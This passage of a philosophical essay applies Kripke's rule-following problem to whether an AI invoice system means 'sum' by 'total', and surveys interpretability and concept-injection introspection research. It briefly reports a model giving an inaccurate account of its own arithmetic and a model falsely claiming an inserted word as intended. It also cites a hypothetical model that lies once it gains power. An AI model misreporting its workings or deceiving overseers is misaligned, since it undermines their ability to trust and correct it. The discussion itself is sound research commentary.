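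Their experiments went further by using untrained language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task at all. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They searched for a translation from these models into a procedure that solves the task. A complicated enough translation gave a perfect match, even on examples they hadn't used to find it, because the translation was supplying the ability that the models lacked. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

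The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it may be impossible to learn from limited data and may fail on new inputs. Simple translations may still be useful, but the results show that a match is informative only if we limit what the translation can do. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set that limit.

This is close to Kripke's point that a machine alone doesn't determine which function it computes. A primitivist can still prefer simple translations, and can adopt the linking principle that a system probably means addition if a simple translation matches its states with the steps of adding. But even if simple translations predict a network's behaviour well, that wouldn't show that the principle is true.

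### From active concepts to beliefs

If engineers discover that a feature for sums is active whenever the invoice system reads the word "total", they still don't know what the system takes its instruction to be. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between finding the concepts active in a system and finding its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting that something is so. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition it is representing, we still have to find out whether it believes the proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

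Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, the long-term goal of keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In chess, the log might record that the system aims to win, thinks a certain move has an 80% chance of winning, and therefore aims to make that move. For the invoice system, we would want the log to record that the system believes "total" means the sum of the lines and aims to report that sum.

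Existing methods can do only parts of this. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the changed board. This is good evidence that it uses a representation of the board, but the researchers could train the probes only because they already knew where the pieces were. In another experiment, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers takes this as a sign that the researchers hadn't found a robust representation of the fact.

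Chalmers says we need a theory of what gives internal states their content to get from a system's internals to its attitudes. Most such theories appeal to what a state responds to, how the system uses it, or both. A state might represent cats because cats normally cause it, or because it makes the system talk about cats. Chalmers thinks that appealing to causes works less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that appealing to use often leaves the content indeterminate. Primitivists can use such a theory only as a linking principle.

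He also suggests that researchers could use a broader notion of attitude to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and aims to keep it at 70 degrees. A primitivist can accept this as a way of predicting behaviour. But if even a thermostat has attitudes in this broad sense, finding them in the invoice system doesn't show that it has any meaning facts of its own.

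Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions from a system's internals alone. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing it. Much like a belief, her acceptance guides what she says in court, and she keeps it consistent with the rest of her case. To tell the two apart, we have to see what she does outside court, such as whether she would leave the client alone with her savings.

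Friedman and Duede think a probe that finds a state corresponding to "true" in a language model can't make this distinction. The state might even correspond to something other than truth, such as what most experts believe, if the two coincide in the examples used to train the probe. They cite a probe that seemed to detect truth but failed on sentences containing "not", because its training examples were all affirmative. They propose combining internal measurements with tests of behaviour in many settings, varying both the evidence available to the system and what is at stake.

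If an internal state in the invoice system seems to encode that "total" means the sum of the lines, engineers could check whether it still guides the system when an invoice includes a refund, when a supplier disputes the figure, or when someone asks the system to correct another program's report. If the state guides the system only on ordinary invoices, it may be a shortcut for one kind of document. Such tests can rule out rival explanations that probes alone would miss.

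### The model's account of its own addition

People ordinarily know what they mean without inferring it from evidence. If language models also knew what they meant in this way, the company could learn a lot by asking the invoice system what it means by "total".

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition gives some reason for caution about self-reports. When the Anthropic researchers asked how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Many people learn this method at school, but the researchers traced the calculation and found the same two parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

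The model described its method incorrectly, but that doesn't show that it was wrong about its meaning. Jones may have no idea how his brain adds 6 and 9, but he still knows that he means addition. The model's explanation does show that 95 is correct, but the model would probably have produced the same explanation whatever was happening inside it. It may also output that "plus" means addition whatever is happening inside it.

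### Detecting planted concepts

A model's report is evidence of its internal state only if the report depends on that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything. In one case, Lindsey recorded the model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a vector for "all caps". When this vector was added to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, the model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

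It did so before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer. Otherwise, a model that kept mentioning a subject could work out from its own words that something was pushing it in that direction. Lindsey also requires that the report be accurate, that it depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report, and that the model first register its state internally instead of just turning an impulse into words. The experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last requirement. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

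Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what a model meant. The experimenters inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. But if they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The injection also produced a false report, since the model claimed to have intended a word that someone else had written.

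Later studies have found higher success rates in some conditions and large variations between conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected a moderate share of injected concepts and never reported one when nothing had been injected. The ability was strongest in models trained to act as assistants, so it seems to depend largely on that later training. Results varied widely by concept. Gemma3-27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well with vivid concepts such as garlic and scorpions, and failed with some abstract ones, such as irony, but also with pillows and mirrors.

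Models can notice an injected concept more easily than they can identify it. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models from the Qwen and Llama families often detected that something had changed but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". This seriously limits the use of self-reports to find out what a model means, because detecting that some concept is present doesn't give a model much authority about which concept it is.

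Prompt wording can also have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was right 75.2% of the time in one condition. When the prompt included a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, its accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because it reported an injection in 97% of cases where there was none.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that is harder to pass by agreeing with the question. They listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which word it was, if any. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. On average, Qwen3-4B was right in 54% of the injected cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. When there was no injection, the models correctly said so 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively. The researchers had first selected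 the concepts that the models located best, so these figures probably overstate how well the models do with concepts in general.

They also found some of the components responsible. One small group affects whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the position it reports. Altering the first group could make a model deny that anything had changed even when the second still carried information about the change's position. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Random changes of the same size didn't produce accurate reports, so the models were responding to more than the size of the change. Some critics think the models merely detect that something unusual has happened. Zou and colleagues answer that this can still be introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way.

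A primitivist couldn't learn what a model means by "plus" even from perfect scores on these tests. The experimenters can check the model's reports because they chose which vector to inject, but nobody can inject a meaning fact and see whether the model recognises it, so the calibration problem described earlier applies here too.

Self-reports could still provide useful evidence about which function a model has learned. Engineers could train a model on examples of a quus-like function, without ever describing it, and ask what the model means by "+". The easiest answer to copy from its training text would be "addition". If the model instead described the function's exception to addition, correctly predicted its own answers to new sums, and changed its description when engineers altered the relevant part of the network, its report would depend on more than imitation.

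## Whether a safety check needs to know what the system means

One response to the argument that nobody can verify what the invoice system means is to accept it and continue with safety checks, because they are about what a system does. Suppose two systems share every disposition, so they report the same figures for the same invoices, ask the same questions and react to complaints in the same way. If one means the sum by "total" and the other means something quus-like, the difference will never change what a supplier is paid.

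We can write out the company's expected loss to see why. Let P(i) be the probability that invoice i arrives, P(r | i) the probability that the system reports r when it does, and L(i, r) the cost of that report to the company. Adding up over every invoice and every possible report gives:

expected loss = Σ P(i) × P(r | i) × L(i, r)

The formula has no term for what the system means. Meaning may help explain why P(r | i) has its value, as Boghossian thinks it does for people. But two systems with the same P(r | i) have the same expected loss, whatever the explanation for that probability.

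The dispositions must include more than how each system responds to invoices. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different parameters, so they might behave differently from each other after further training. If "alike in every disposition" includes how each system would change under training, the argument is hard to fault. What a system means might still affect how we ought to treat it, but that is a separate question from whether it is safe to use.

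In practice, though, nobody has a complete list of a system's dispositions. Engineers have to estimate the missing ones from test results and a partial understanding of the system's internals, and knowing what the system means might help them.

### What knowing the meaning would add

Suppose the system reports $5 for the $12,400 invoice. The company wants to know whether the system made a mistake or followed a different rule, because the two need different repairs. If someone points out to Smith that she forgot to carry, she will change her answer, but a person who meant another function would defend her answer. A mistake may not happen again, while a system that follows the quus-like rule will report $5 for every invoice above $10,000.

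These are differences in what the system would do, and engineers can test for them. They can run the same invoice again, try other large ones, and tell the system that it left something out. Suppose it reports $5 every time and defends the figure. It might mean the sum and be very bad at large invoices, or it might mean the quus-like function and be applying it correctly. The system needs the same repair in both cases, and the distinction doesn't affect whether the company should use it. The distinction would matter if the company wanted to blame the system, since we judge a careless accountant differently from one who follows her own rule.

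Meaning can also explain what someone does in a new case. When the accountant adds up the longest invoice she has ever seen, we can say she got the right figure because she means the sum by "total" and was doing what we asked. A list of her dispositions would include the figure without explaining it. But a description of how a system works can also explain its figures. If a program adds each line in turn to a running total, that explains its report on a long invoice and helps us predict its other reports.

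An explanation in terms of meaning can predict what a system will do only when combined with assumptions about its ability and motives. Smith means addition but still gets sums wrong. Arvan's imagined model understands the instruction to tell the truth but lies once it has power. Even if engineers could see directly that a system meant addition, they would still have to find out whether it could add large amounts and whether it would report the results honestly.

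Knowing the meaning could still give them more confidence beyond the tested range. Here is an example with invented figures. Engineers think it as likely as not that a system means the sum. They expect 95% of systems that mean the sum to get the $12,400 invoice right, and 40% of systems that don't. The probability of a correct report is then:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675

If they learned that the system meant the sum, the probability of a correct report would rise from 67.5% to 95%. But if they inspected the program and found that it treats amounts above $10,000 exactly as it treats smaller ones, they might be 99.9% sure of a correct report, and learning what the system means would then add almost nothing. We trust pocket calculators with new sums for a similar reason, though hardly anyone thinks a calculator means addition.

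Knowing what a system means could be a shortcut to learning how it is disposed to behave. This would be most useful for a large model whose workings nobody understands, but meaning is also hardest to establish in such a model. Engineers would have to infer what the model means from its behaviour and internals, and they could usually use the same evidence to predict its reports directly.

The check does need meaning in one place, to fill in L(i, r). A complete list of the system's reports doesn't show which of them are wrong. Somebody has to know what the system was supposed to report, and this depends on what the instruction means.

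### Judging the system by the company's meaning

The company gave the instruction, so it can judge the reports by what the company meant. By that standard, reporting $5 for the $12,400 invoice is wrong whatever the system means by "total", even if the system means nothing by the word.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar proposal about objectives. He would call a machine beneficial if its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives, whereas AI researchers have traditionally called a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its own. The difficulty, he says, is that our objectives are in us, not in the machines. A machine built to achieve our objectives would be uncertain what they were, so it would ask permission, accept correction and allow people to switch it off.

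Russell isn't discussing primitive meaning facts, and an author's objective can differ from the meaning of her instruction. Suppose a supplier lists the same $500 delivery twice on an invoice whose lines add up to $12,400. The company asked the system for the sum of the lines, so $12,400 is the correct report, but the company wants to pay only the $11,900 it owes. It could judge the report by its instruction or by its objective. Both standards come from people, and a system that reported $12,400 and queried the repeated line would satisfy both.

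The company is now asking only whether the system's reports are the ones its instruction calls for. This avoids most of the argument that understanding could never be verified, because that argument concerns what the system means. Once we know what the company meant, we can check the report on any invoice by adding up the lines. For a short program, a proof can even verify the reports strictly. Two copies that give the same reports will both pass or both fail, even if one means something quus-like.

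The company still has to rely on statistics or on the system's internals to predict how the system will handle invoices larger than any in the test. This is ordinary uncertainty about a machine's behavior, and engineers can reduce it without knowing what the system means.

### The auditor and the manager

The other remaining problem is what the company itself means. Suppose a manager wrote the instruction. If primitivists are right, what she meant by "total" is a primitive fact about her. She can know it without working it out from evidence, as Jones knows that he means addition, so she is well placed to judge the reports. But she can't read thousands of them, so she asks an auditor to do it.

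The auditor has to find out what the manager means. Suppose he writes it down as a formula, in which a₁ to aₙ are the amounts on the lines of the invoice:

total = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

He then proves that the program computes this formula. His proof doesn't show that the formula is what the manager meant. If she meant the total before tax, and suppliers list tax on a separate line, he has proved that the program reliably does the wrong thing. He can ask her and show her some sample invoices, but he has to interpret her answers, and the samples fit more than one rule, so Kripke's sceptic could raise the same doubt again.

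The company has still gained something, because the auditor is trying to understand another person. The manager resembles the auditor in the ways that made it reasonable to think that the new accountant meant the sum. The company has replaced a question about machines that nobody knows how to answer with the question of what a colleague means, which people answer every day and usually get right.

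The auditor also doesn't need to rule out every other interpretation of what the manager meant. If she meant a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long to write on any invoice, he would reach the same verdict on every report he could ever see as he would if she meant addition. He only needs to know how her meaning applies to invoices that could arrive, and he may learn more about that from a few well-chosen questions about tax, refunds and discounts than from another thousand routine samples.

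Sometimes there may be no definite meaning to find. Someone can believe in primitive meaning facts without thinking that every word has a settled application in every case. Suppose an invoice arrives with some lines in dollars and others in euros. The manager's instruction covers invoices she never thought about, but she may not have meant anything definite about mixed currencies. If so, she would have to decide what she wants, and until she does, it would be unfair to mark the system's report as wrong. A system that stops and asks, as Russell recommends, would do best here.

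The company could also use a second AI system as the auditor. This system doesn't have to mean anything either, because the company can judge its verdicts by what the manager meant. But it will have untested cases of its own, and someone who understands the manager has to check at least some of its work.

### Five red apples

Kripke's sceptical solution keeps our talk of meaning but gives up the facts behind it, so it would also do away with the primitive fact about the manager. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it replaces the question of what would make the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true with the questions of when we may appropriately assert it and what use it is to us to assert it in those circumstances.

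In one of Kripke's examples, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. If they keep agreeing in cases like this, each may say that the other means five by "five". If the customer started giving bizarre answers, the grocer would begin to lose his justification for saying so. Such judgements are useful because we need to know whom we can deal with. On this account, it is a brute fact about people that they find the same answers natural after similar training.

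Meaning addition takes a little more than giving right answers. Under the conditions quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones's answers must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones. His wrong answers must not often be bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57, and he should seem to be following our procedure even when he makes a mistake.

Other people are essential because they can correct a speaker. Kripke considers a Robinson Crusoe alone on his island since birth. If Crusoe feels sure that "green" applies to a blue object, nobody is there to disagree, so whatever seems right to him is right. In a community, others can judge that a speaker is wrong however confident she feels.

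On this account, the manager's auditor doesn't have to discover a primitive fact about her. He may say that he understands her if he and the manager agree in enough cases and can correct each other when they don't. The same would apply to the invoice system.

Primitivism and the sceptical solution may be closer than they look. Kusch (2006), in *Semantic primitivism*, interprets the sceptical solution as a form of primitivism. He argues that at least three of the four best-known defenders of the primitive answer (Boghossian, McDowell, Philip Pettit and Wright) are much closer to Kripke's Wittgenstein than to the conception of meaning that the sceptic attacks. But the views still differ about the auditor. Primitivists think he could agree with the manager on every invoice they discuss and still be wrong about what she means.

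### Can a model be corrected?

The invoice system agrees with the accountants in thousands of simple cases. A report of $5 would count heavily against it, because that is the kind of bizarre answer Kripke has in mind. The condition about procedure could be a problem for some language models, such as the one that wrote out steps leading to a wrong sum and then gave the right one. Correction is the hardest condition to assess. If a pocket calculator goes wrong, we can only repair it or throw it away.

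Barman and colleagues think that speakers are open to correction in a way that models under test are not. Other people hold a speaker to a rule through an ongoing practice, since they can object to what she says tomorrow. A model is scored against a benchmark, which Barman and colleagues describe as a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. They add that even an ongoing practice would settle only which answers count as correct, and wouldn't reveal what ability produces them.

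A benchmark is a fixed record, but so is a written exam, and we don't conclude that exam candidates are outside the practice of arithmetic. We count them as taking part because teachers mark their work before the exam and employers complain about their mistakes afterwards. Models are corrected in similar ways. During training, people rate their answers and the developer adjusts the parameters accordingly. When a model is in use, a customer can object to a figure and ask for another, and the developer can train the next version on the complaints.

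How much this shows depends on what the correction achieves. A pupil who accepts that she forgot to carry will carry in the next sum too. Engineers can check whether the invoice system does the same by correcting one report and then giving it a different invoice with the same difficulty. They should also try correcting it when it is right. If it correctly reports $12,400 but changes the total to $5 when someone insists, it simply accepts whatever correction it is given, and a person who did that wouldn't be a competent adder. The correction should also last. If the system repeats the mistake in its next conversation because nobody has stored the complaint or retrained it, the accountants have corrected only that report, not the system.

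A system could plausibly pass all of these tests. Fenoglio would still deny that passing them showed it had joined the practice, because taking part depends on having a position among people who hold one another to account, and no behavioural evidence could establish that the system has one. Fenoglio therefore treats alignment as a matter of engineering constraints within human institutions, which remain responsible for what the system does.

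Kripke's conditions are less demanding. They concern whether the community may say that Jones means addition, and Jones doesn't need to have anything at stake. Fenoglio's requirement is about who is accountable for a wrong payment, which matters to the company's lawyers but won't help its engineers predict the payment. If Kripke's conditions are the right ones, an AI system could meet them, and we would be entitled to say that it means addition without settling whether it has any inner life.

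### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

The main objection to the sceptical solution is that agreement can't make an answer right. Suppose Smith, who forgets to carry, is judging whether Jones means addition. Smith gives 28 for 19 + 19 and Jones gives 38. If agreement with Smith were the test, each correct answer Jones gave to a sum that requires carrying would count against him.

Boghossian uses the case of a judge who has reason to think that she is making mistakes, perhaps because she is drunk, to argue that Kripke's condition needs changing. Jones's answers should have to agree with hers only when she has been adding reliably. But if she has been adding reliably, her answers are the sums, so the condition comes down to this:

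We may say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in reply to most of the questions so far.

The condition no longer mentions a judge, so Boghossian, who takes the point from Colin McGinn, concludes that our ordinary standard for saying that someone means addition doesn't refer to a community. Kripke can't object that this takes the word "sum" for granted, because he uses ordinary words to state his own conditions and never doubts that there are facts about what numbers add up to.

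A defender can reply that Kripke doesn't claim that agreement makes answers right. He describes when people say that someone means addition, and he denies that he is giving conditions under which that would be true. Boghossian answers that the solution can then only be a description. It can describe how accountants come to say that a system understands "total" after a certain number of matching reports, but not whether they should say so, which is what a company wants to know when deciding whether to let the system make payments.

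In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn argues that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its dispositions are also finite, so everything its members would ever say fits a quus-like function as well, and whatever seems right to all of them will be right. He concludes that Kripke's Wittgenstein fails to explain what it is for a rule to be in force in a way that makes this possible in public but impossible in private.

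A hundred invoice systems could check one another's work, each reporting $5 for any sum above $10,000 and correcting any other that reports a sum of $12,400. They would agree and accept correction, and by their standards a system that reported the sum would have failed to understand. Fenoglio would say that conventions among machines count as norms only if people adopt them. A defender of the sceptical solution can add that the company belongs to a different community, whose members find $12,400 the natural answer. A primitivist can say that the hundred systems are wrong because the company meant the sum, and that they would still be wrong if the company's accountants came to agree with them.

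The company can add up the lines of an invoice with a program that someone has proved correct, so it doesn't have to rely on agreement. If the instruction were to flag unreasonable expenses, the company would have no such program and would have to compare the system's flags with the judgement of its staff. The staff's agreement might be its best evidence of which expenses are unreasonable. But if everyone in the office had overlooked the same inflated hotel bill for years, the comparison would count a correct flag on that bill as an error.
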